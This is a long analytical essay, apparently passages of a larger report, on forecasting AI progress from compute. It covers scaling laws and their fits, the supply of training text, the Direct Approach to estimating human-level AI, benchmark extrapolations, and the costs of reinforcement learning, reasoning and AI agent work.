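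His claim that algorithms don't change the exponent is too strong, and Hoffmann's discovery is a counterexample. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most new compute on larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean about five times the parameters but only twice the data. By Hoffmann's formula, a developer who kept following that advice would eventually train on too little data, and reducible loss would fall with an exponent of only 0.077. Each halving of reducible loss would take about 8,000 times the compute. Hoffmann's approach of growing model size and data at about the same rate reduces this to 88 times, and finding it required only a better understanding of training. The early transformer experiments are also consistent with a change in the exponent, since the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale. Most yearly gains may still change only the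 constant, but a forecaster can't assume that all of them will.

Ord leaves open the possibility that scaling will succeed. He points out that a slightly better model may be worth far more money, so companies could keep paying for it even as the cost rises steeply. He also notes that people learn without reading the whole internet, so some other method of learning must scale much better.

### Whether the laws still hold

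*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones. The best recent public test comes from Marin, a project that trains models in the open. According to its *About Delphi*, the team published a forecast before using 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

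Forecasting this well takes a lot of care. *Meta Models* (2026) compared methods on the same set of models, fitting each method to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and testing it on seven larger runs. The Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average, whereas a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149. The second error is large compared with the entire reducible loss at 10²³ FLOP, which the corrected formula puts at about 0.21 nats, although the two projects measured loss on different text.

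Other recent papers also find that the formula could be improved, but they don't find that scaling has stopped. *Skaling* (2026) links the effects of model size and data differently. On one large collection of runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but it barely helped with the furthest predictions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds usable laws even for models with a few million parameters, if researchers tune every run carefully. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys earlier work and finds that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can all change a study's conclusions.

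These tests used far less training compute than the largest models. Marin's biggest run used one five-thousandth as much as Grok 4. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that any error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that uncertainty about the floor makes the extrapolation even less certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a wrong estimate of the floor also distorts the estimate of the exponent.

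Uncertainty about the floor is a serious problem at Grok 4's scale, where the corrected formula leaves only 0.05 nats of reducible loss and the floor's standard error is 0.03 nats. Hoffmann's original fit predicts a total loss of 1.77 nats for the same run, which is below the corrected floor of 1.82. Nobody can tell from these data how close the largest models are to the limit, so the table of halvings is much more reliable on how much compute each halving takes than on how many halvings remain.

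Outsiders have mostly had to rely on anecdotes about the largest models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects press reports from late 2024 that larger models, including OpenAI's Orion, had improved less than their developers hoped. A year later, Tunguz reported in *gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact* that Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind saw "no walls in sight" after Gemini 3. Vinyals works for the company that made the model, and he credited later stages of training as well as pre-training. Neither account includes a loss figure, and a model can disappoint even if its loss fell exactly as predicted.

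### Running short of text

The laws assume that developers can keep finding new text. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues projected that an efficient run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26 times Grok 4's total, would need 216 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will be as large as the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra data to make them cheap to run.

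When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the formula's model-size term and data term are nearly equal. If the supply of text stopped growing, a developer could keep shrinking the model-size term with larger models, but the data term would stay the same, so even unlimited compute would reduce the reducible loss by at most about half. With enough new text, the same improvement takes 49 times the compute and nearly seven times the data.

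Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to about four passes over the data worked almost as well as fresh text. Further passes remained useful up to about sixteen, and the gains ended at forty. Four passes count as roughly four times the data, and training a model four times larger to match would take sixteen times the compute. Repetition therefore lets compute grow by about one more order of magnitude before the shortage of text starts to reduce the gains.

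Beyond that, extra computation can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens, repeated many times. Loss fell and then rose, because the models were memorising the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. An earlier formula for repeated data missed this rise because its developers had left out most of the runs in which it happened. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looks for the lowest loss possible from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful, by adjusting the number of passes and the techniques that discourage memorising.

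Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue through model-generated text, learning from other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each example. Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortage, since a model produces its own attempts, but its compute requirements follow different rules. A shortage of text makes pre-training require more compute than the simple formula implies, and is a better argument for pessimism than Kaplan's exponent.

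### Which loss would be human-level

To turn these laws into a compute requirement, a forecaster has to choose a target loss, and the laws don't identify the right one. A model that reached the loss floor would predict text as well as is possible from the preceding words, which is better than any person can. Models might reach human-level ability at most jobs well before that. But that ability might also depend on things people seldom write down, in which case no loss on ordinary text would guarantee it.

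Average loss can also hide large gains in ability. Suppose that one token in ten thousand can be predicted only by following a long argument, and that a model improves from giving those tokens a 1% probability to giving them nearly 100%. That improvement could be enough to make the model capable of research. Yet its average loss would fall by less than 0.0005 nats, far less than the error of even the best forecasts of loss.

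Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, comparing loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly without showing which inventions are behind the growth. The loss curve looks the same whether reaching human-level ability means halving Grok 4's reducible loss once or three times. With today's algorithms, the training run would cost tens of billions of dollars if it takes one halving, and tens or hundreds of trillions if it takes three.

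## How capability grows with compute

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, for choosing a target loss for human-level AI. They imagine an expert who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model can write something as long as a scientific paper before the expert becomes confident who wrote it, they assume the model is at least as competent as the people it imitates.

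### From loss to length of text

Suppose a person wrote the text. For each token, a perfect judge compares how likely a person was to choose it with how likely the model was. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidence the token provides. On average it equals the gap between the model's loss and the natural unpredictability of human writing. If the floor in Hoffmann's formula is that unpredictability, the gap is the reducible loss. The evidence adds up from token to token until the judge reaches the odds they want:

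> tokens read before deciding ≈ slowdown × ln(odds wanted) ÷ reducible loss

The slowdown is how many times more text a real expert needs than a perfect judge. At a reducible loss of 0.14 nats, a perfect judge needs about 16 tokens to reach odds of ten to one. An expert with a slowdown of ten needs about 160.

A text ten times longer therefore needs a tenth of the reducible loss. Because reducible loss falls so slowly with compute (the exponent is 0.154 in Hoffmann's printed formula), that takes an enormous increase:

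> compute ratio = 10^(1/0.154) ≈ 3,000,000

The corrected exponent of 0.178 from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a factor of about 400,000. The table is based on an assumed slowdown of ten and assumed odds of ten to one.

| Length of text, tokens | Reducible loss needed, nats | Training FLOP, printed formula | Training FLOP, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 6 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²² |
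| 1,000 | 0.023 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 6 × 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.00023 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10³⁹ |

At the late-2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the corrected formula implies that the compute for 1,000 convincing tokens would cost about $30 billion, and the compute for 10,000 would cost $10 quadrillion. The second figure depends on a very long extrapolation, to a reducible loss of 0.0023 nats, which is less than a tenth of the standard error of the loss floor.

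The compute estimate also depends on two guesses, the slowdown and how long the text has to be. Epoch AI polled its own staff on the slowdown and got a median of 53. Using 53 instead of 10 cuts the estimate by a factor of about 12,000 on the corrected formula and 50,000 on the printed one, because an expert who notices less is easier to fool. For the text, Epoch AI started from the length of a scientific paper and settled on an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. On the corrected formula, the estimates for the two ends of that range differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

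*Now THIS is forecasting* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) varied these guesses in Epoch AI's interactive model. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2033. Requiring texts ten times longer moved it to 2057, and assuming that experts are only two to five times slower than a perfect judge moved it to 2076. In a related version of the model, the corrected scaling law lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

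Barnett and Besiroglu suggested ways to narrow the range. Researchers could measure the slowdown by timing volunteers as they try to spot machine-written text. They could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare its estimates with the compute programs needed to master those games. The 2023 paper includes neither test.

### Two hundred years of the world's income

In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) used the same reasoning to estimate how much compute an AI scientist would need. Liu started with data from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60–70% of the time. From the amount of text they had seen, Liu estimated a slowdown of 5 to 14 and used 10. At that value, GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, should be able to write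 about 150 words before a reader could be fairly sure that an AI had written them.

A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, or 27 times as many. By the printed formula, a model that could write one convincingly would need 27^(1/0.153) times GPT-4's compute, or about two billion times. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost $20 quadrillion, or 200 years of the world's output. If the world spent half its output on the project and grew by 2% a year, it would finish in 2133. Liu concluded that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, but perhaps a system with better data or a better architecture.

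The corrected scaling law lowers the compute needed for a 27-fold increase in length from two billion times as much to about 100 million times. It also gives GPT-4 a lower reducible loss, of about 0.08 nats. If the slowdown factor is still ten, GPT-4 could write about 230 words before being detected, and a full paper would take only about ten million times GPT-4's compute. At late-2026 prices, that would cost between $200 trillion and $2 quadrillion, which is roughly two to twenty years of the world's output and still far more than any company or government could pay.

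One reader replied to Liu that nine orders of magnitude is a strong reason to doubt that language models will scale to AGI within about eight years, but only a weak reason to doubt it over ten to forty. The date of 2133 is based on a fixed price of computation, but that price has been falling for decades. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware gives 1.5 times more compute per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times more efficient. Multiplied and rounded down, these rates make effective compute grow tenfold a year, so an increase of nine orders of magnitude over GPT-4 would take nine years. It would take about fourteen if investment stopped growing.

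If investment kept growing at that rate for nine years, spending on a training run would multiply by about 3,800. It would reach $38 billion starting from Liu's $10 million, or $230 billion starting from the $61 million that Epoch AI estimated for the largest training run of 2023. The largest technology companies could fund the first amount but might struggle to fund the second. Nearly half of the nine orders of magnitude would have to come from better algorithms, which is the least certain part of the estimate. The reply therefore makes Liu's requirement look much less hopeless if recent trends continue for most of a decade.

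### Whether a worker has to pass as human

Liu's calculation estimates the compute needed for a model that writes papers nobody can tell from human ones, which isn't the same as doing good science. Barnett and Besiroglu make this distinction themselves. They treat the compute needed for perfect imitation as an upper limit on the compute needed for competence, because a program can play superb Go in a style that no human player would use. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives programming as another example. Writing code that experts can't tell from an expert's would be enough to show that a model can program, but it isn't necessary.

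How far the true requirement lies below the limit is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's interactive model counts the orders of magnitude from 10²⁵ FLOP up to the limit and places its estimate five-sevenths of the way up, a fraction that the scaling law does not determine. For a limit of 10³⁴ FLOP, the estimate is about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

There is good reason to think the gap is larger. The judge can identify a model by a harmless habit just as well as by a mistake, for example if it uses "moreover" slightly too often in a paper whose results are all right. A perfect imitator of human text must also match the habits of millions of writers, which no single scientist can do. People are poor at predicting text. Liu mentions a 2022 study in which GPT-3 seemed to predict it better than people did, though Liu had not studied it in detail. If that is right, people do human-level work with a prediction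 error far higher than the Direct Approach would require of a machine.

The upper limit also has weaknesses. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the same approach, argues that important new papers differ from everything published before them, so a model that imitates existing papers may only learn to restate what people already know. The commenter also doubts that a scaling law for internet text applies to scientific writing. And an expert who only reads a paper can't always tell whether the experiment it describes took place. A model might therefore pass this test without being able to run a laboratory, in which case the computing power needed to pass would underestimate the computing power needed to do science.

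Mathematics avoids most of that problem, because a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated in one batch. Many of these have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Even the lowest corrected version of Liu's estimate, about 2 × 10³² FLOP, is some 400,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI has not published how much compute its system used, but no company could have paid for a run that large. At least in mathematics, AI has therefore produced useful papers with far less compute than perfect imitation is supposed to need.

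### Tests with a top score

Other forecasters extend a graph of test scores instead of using an imaginary judge. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, did this with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. He treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. His curve reaches 90% at 10¹⁰ petaFLOP and levels off near 95%, and he concluded that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

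A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 10¹⁰ petaFLOP is 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have already used more than this in known training runs. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Forethought, and the figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Shukla's 90% | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Shukla's 95% | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Shukla sets the threshold for AGI at half of GPT-4's training compute, which would cost about $10 million at late-2026 prices. He assigns the same amount of compute to Claude 4.1, which was already on sale when he wrote. Taken literally, his graph implies that human-level AI needs very little compute, although he presents it as evidence of a wall.

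The curve is also poorly supported. He fixed its position with two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He set its shape with an exponent of 0.34, which he calls the compute exponent. But in Hoffmann's formula, 0.34 describes how loss falls with the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is less than half as large.

The main problem is that scores can't exceed 100%, which better data would not change. By Shukla's estimate, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Gains shrink like this on any test with a top score once the models know most of the answers. Going from 90% to 95% halves the mistakes, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, but the second improvement looks half as big on the graph. A ten-year-old and a professor of mathematics might both get full marks on a times tables test, so their scores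 wouldn't show how much more mathematics the professor knows.

Predictions based on low scores can also be misleading. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks on which many models scored below 20 out of 100. On one group of tasks, making a model ten times larger had added about 4 points. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take a model 10¹⁵ times larger. But PaLM, then Google's newest model, had improved faster than this, and Barak thought that completing the whole benchmark might take a model only ten or more times larger than PaLM. Scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the compute needed to complete a test is hard to predict from either end of the curve.

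*Intelligence Test* (2025) counts the wrong answers a system gives before it finds a right one. This measure has no top score, and it leads to a far more pessimistic answer. A system counts as autonomous if both the average and the variance of that number are finite. If current trends extend to general tasks, an autonomous system would need a model so large that the H100s to hold it would be worth many times as much as Apple. The standard for autonomy is extremely strict, because even a small chance of never finding the answer makes the average infinite. A person could fail it too, since most people have problems they would never solve.

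### What happened on harder tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that a plateau in scores on an easier test reveals little about whether AI capability is still growing. The tier is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned to challenge AI systems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Shukla published his claim of a scaling wall in the middle of this 14-month rise.

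The two scores are for different sets of problems. The original set had 50, and the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026 had 43. The release was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to better questions, but most of it can't be. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model as good as Astra should have scored well over half on the old set, not 5%.

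METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and use those times to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put it at about 12 hours, or about 200 times as long, for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three years after GPT-4.

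Those figures provide a check on the Direct Approach. If task length depended on compute in the same way as the length of a convincing text, a 200-fold increase would have taken about 10¹³ times the compute, even under the corrected formula. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, three years of progress would raise the effective increase to about 700 times, still less than a ten-billionth of what the formula requires. The scaling law for text may still be correct, since developers also train models directly on completing tasks, and a model can finish a task without sounding like the person who would have done it.

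Time-horizon measurements also have limits. METR (May 2026) considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its result for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is only a lower bound. It also found in March 2026 that its modelling choices had inflated recent values by up to 20%. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low to be of much use in practice. Barak pointed out that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step is likely to go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, a model that succeeds half the time at 12 hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Reaching 99% at 12 hours would take six more doublings of the horizon, or about two years if it keeps doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic estimates.

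The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests on one scale. When the same models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, researchers can work out how much harder the second is and join the two, so the scale doesn't end when the easy test does. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sounder basis for extrapolation than any single test. Epoch AI's pages give these scores for some of the leading models:

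| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by about 14 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each order of magnitude adds about 14 points, and there is no sign so far that this gain is shrinking. But no one knows which score corresponds to a human worker. If it is 30 points above Astra's, the trend implies about two more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and if it is 130 points above, more than nine. The index is good evidence that returns to compute have held up, but we can't determine from it how much compute human-level AI would need.

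### Work that is easy to check

Results from late 2026 support the same conclusion as the tests. Besides the mathematical manuscripts, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that an AI system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for. They note that some of these achievements were very expensive to run, and they work for a company that sells AI. Still, anyone who believed in 2023 that such work would need a million times GPT-4's training compute was almost certainly wrong.

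A computer can check the answers to all these tasks. Lean can check a proof, a test suite can check a translated program, and an attempted exploit can confirm a security flaw. Developers can therefore train models automatically on huge numbers of such tasks, and a system can discard its failed attempts. Test designers also prefer questions with definite answers because they are easy to mark. The record therefore covers the part of human work where progress should be fastest, and other kinds of work could still require far more compute.

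Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) studied less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

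Two papers are a very small sample, and Astra came out after the study, so newer systems may do better. The failure is still informative, because the agents could already write and run the code, yet their work didn't satisfy researchers who knew the problem well. That kind of judgement has no answer key, and neither text loss nor any of the scores above measures it. We can't tell from the rejections whether the remedy is ten times more compute, a million times more, or a better way to train models on work that only an expert can assess.

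## What reinforcement learning and long reasoning cost, compared with human labour

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI instead improved o1, its first reasoning model, by using reinforcement learning to teach it to write a long chain of thought, in which it tries out ideas and checks them before answering. Newer systems therefore need extra computation for both reinforcement learning and reasoning. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once, while building the model, but reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

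Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to write its own practice answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems and a program marks all 768 answers. The training software then makes successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less so. An attempt can be about 14,000 tokens long, yet the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, whereas in pre-training the model can learn from every token.

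Long reasoning is expensive because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so thinking for 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much. Suppose a company spends $500 million on training, and its model answers ten billion questions using ten cents of reasoning for each. Training then costs five cents per answer. If customers ask twice as many questions, training costs only 2.5 cents per answer, but reasoning still costs ten cents, so the company's total bill for reasoning doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion.

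Nearly all the extra computation in the first reasoning models recurred with each answer. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the computation used to train them, while their best results took about 30 times as much computation per answer. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since then. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

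### From two charts to a factor of a million

In October 2025 Ord argued that these increases could not go on for long. His evidence was two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for thinking about each problem. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about two orders of magnitude, but OpenAI left the numbers off them.

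On the graph for thinking, 100 times the compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar gains for other models and tests. On the graph for reinforcement learning, 100 times the compute raised the score only from about 33% to about 66%, so the line is roughly half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

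A later OpenAI graph seemed to confirm this, because the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Ord also compared o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5. In each case the newer model needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as he expected from ten times as much reinforcement learning. But he assumed the tenfold increase for GPT-5, because OpenAI has not published the figure.

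He then asked how much reinforcement learning would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each of those steps took about 100 times the pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that a developer would need about 1,000 times the inference compute to get the same gain by letting a model think for longer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so:

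> 100 × pre-training ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000² = 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

The figure of one million is partly due to rounding. The line is slightly more than half as steep, since it rises 33 points compared with 60, and the last two GPT steps each took about 70 times the compute, not 100. Using those numbers gives about 110,000, which is still far more than anyone could pay for.

Reinforcement learning has improved models a lot, even if it scales this badly. Ord's explanation is that developers started by spending almost nothing on it, so the early increases barely affected the total cost of training. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The table assumes that each took half of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and keeps spending on pre-training fixed.

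| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total cost of training | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $247 million | – |
| 10% | $270 million | 1.1 times |
| Equal, as in Grok 4 | $490 million | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | $2.7 billion | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | $25 billion | 9.2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | $245 trillion | 9,900 times |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning together doubled the total cost. The next multiplies it by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. The cost in the last row is more than two years of the world's economic output. Ord thought that a further tenfold increase might give developers another jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5, and that cheap gains would then end. Developers would then have to rely mainly on letting models think for longer, which would add to the cost of every answer.

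### How much the slope can change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts part of his argument. It agrees that if a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, longer reasoning is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps with new, harder tasks largely by training models to use longer outputs. But it disputes Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

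Epoch AI also objects that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. It thinks OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when building o1 and o3, because that training was a small part of the total cost. Since then, developers have probably found better methods and practice tasks.

The slope matters a great deal because it determines the exponent in Ord's calculation. If the line were twice as steep, improving from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the reinforcement learning instead of 10,000, and the equivalent of a GPT generation would take 1,000 times instead of a million. A 1,000-fold increase from Grok 4 would cost about $245 billion. No company could easily pay this for one model, but it is a third of what the four largest buyers of data-centre hardware plan to invest in 2026.

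Epoch AI's evidence that slopes can change this much comes from the study by Khatri and colleagues. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems under different recipes. They kept back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

> R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

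R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

Recipes differed in how steeply their success rates rose with compute and in the ceiling those rates approached. The best one levelled off at 61%, give or take two points, and Epoch AI reads its curve as more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better at first did worse with more compute.

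The gains can also end suddenly under this formula. With B at about 2, which the researchers measured for their best recipe, four times the compute takes a model from 20% of its possible gain to 80%. Another fourfold increase takes it to 98%. After that, extra compute adds almost nothing, and the developer has to raise the ceiling to improve the model further.

Some ways of raising the ceiling, like the more precise arithmetic, take almost no extra compute, which supports Epoch AI's view that better methods can make up for a lot of compute. Others support Ord, because they rely on longer answers or larger models, which both tend to make every later use more expensive. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling, and a much larger model needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning to beat the small model's final score.

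The study is a weak guide to the largest models because its longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on recent Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis and finds that both fit the data very well. Both predict maths results reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they are less reliable for coding and planning. Ord's forecast extends a line by a factor of a million, so it could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. His argument about the total bill is much safer because it depends only on the fact that reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training.

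### The year after GPT-5

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord wrote. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI's capability index rose slightly faster than its recent trend. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and linked this to reasoning models.

This is less of a problem for Ord than it seems, because he had allowed for another jump after GPT-5 and has since said that he expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, not 2026. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of spending on compute.

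Nobody outside OpenAI can say what produced the improvement in Astra, because the company has not published how much compute it used. OpenAI could have increased reinforcement learning tenfold, as Ord expected, or trained a larger model, or found better algorithms. The next step should be much more expensive if the improvement came from more reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI's reply looks right if it came from better algorithms. The results of 2026 rule out the idea that reinforcement learning was already exhausted when GPT-5 came out, but they don't show what the next improvement will cost.

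### What an hour of AI work costs

Capability tests usually leave out the price of the work. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, proposed measuring it by an hourly cost. This is the cost of having a model do a task that it completes half the time, divided by the number of hours a skilled person would need. If running a model costs $26 on a task that would take a skilled person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

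METR had published a chart showing how the length of task each model can complete grows with the money spent running it. Every curve eventually flattens. Ord marked two points on each curve. The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest, and beyond it each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The saturation point is where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so completing tasks that are 1% longer takes 10% more money. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is arbitrary.

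| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350, at 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13, at 45 minutes | $120, at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13, at the start of its plateau |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and about $240 for a two-hour task. The extra 75 minutes therefore cost about $230, or $184 an hour, compared with an average of $120 an hour for the whole two-hour task. These figures are for work that fails half the time. If a failed attempt is worthless, each success costs twice as much, which raises o3's cost to $700 an hour at its limit.

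Ord found that models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. He concluded that METR's trend in task length comes partly from spending that cannot keep growing, and that practical use of AI will fall further and further behind that trend. He called the evidence moderate and listed its limits. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's newer ones from those of o1, so their true costs may be several times lower. Some curves turn up at the end because a model gave its answer only at the last moment, which makes it hard to tell where they flatten. He compared cost with task length rather than release date, and calculated no trend lines.

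A more serious problem with Ord's method is that the chart shows the most a model may spend on a task, which can be far more than it usually spends. To score well, a model also has to finish some tasks much longer than the length Ord divides by, so the spending limit has to be high enough for those. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29 at public prices, but by Ord's method it needed a spending limit of over $10 to reach that length. Recent leading models have completed tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

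Those figures make AI look too cheap because they count only successes, which were probably the cheaper attempts. Ord's figures make it look too expensive, and are a worse guide to what a company would pay if it stopped runs that became too expensive. For software tasks of a few hours, the main obstacle in 2025 was probably the models' failures rather than their price.

Failure can also make long tasks expensive. If a model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and its risk of failure stays constant, it would complete a month's work (160 hours) about once in 10,000 attempts. If it could instead succeed half the time on 24-hour tasks, it would need only about 100 attempts, which would save as much money as two years of prices falling tenfold each year. The actual cost would be lower because people can split a long job into parts and reuse work from failed attempts, but reliability would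 still matter more than the price of a token.

### What the same work costs a year later

Ord's comparison covers models that were among the best when they came out. A company can often wait and buy the same ability for less. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, if an AI could first build a complicated piece of software for $50,000, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

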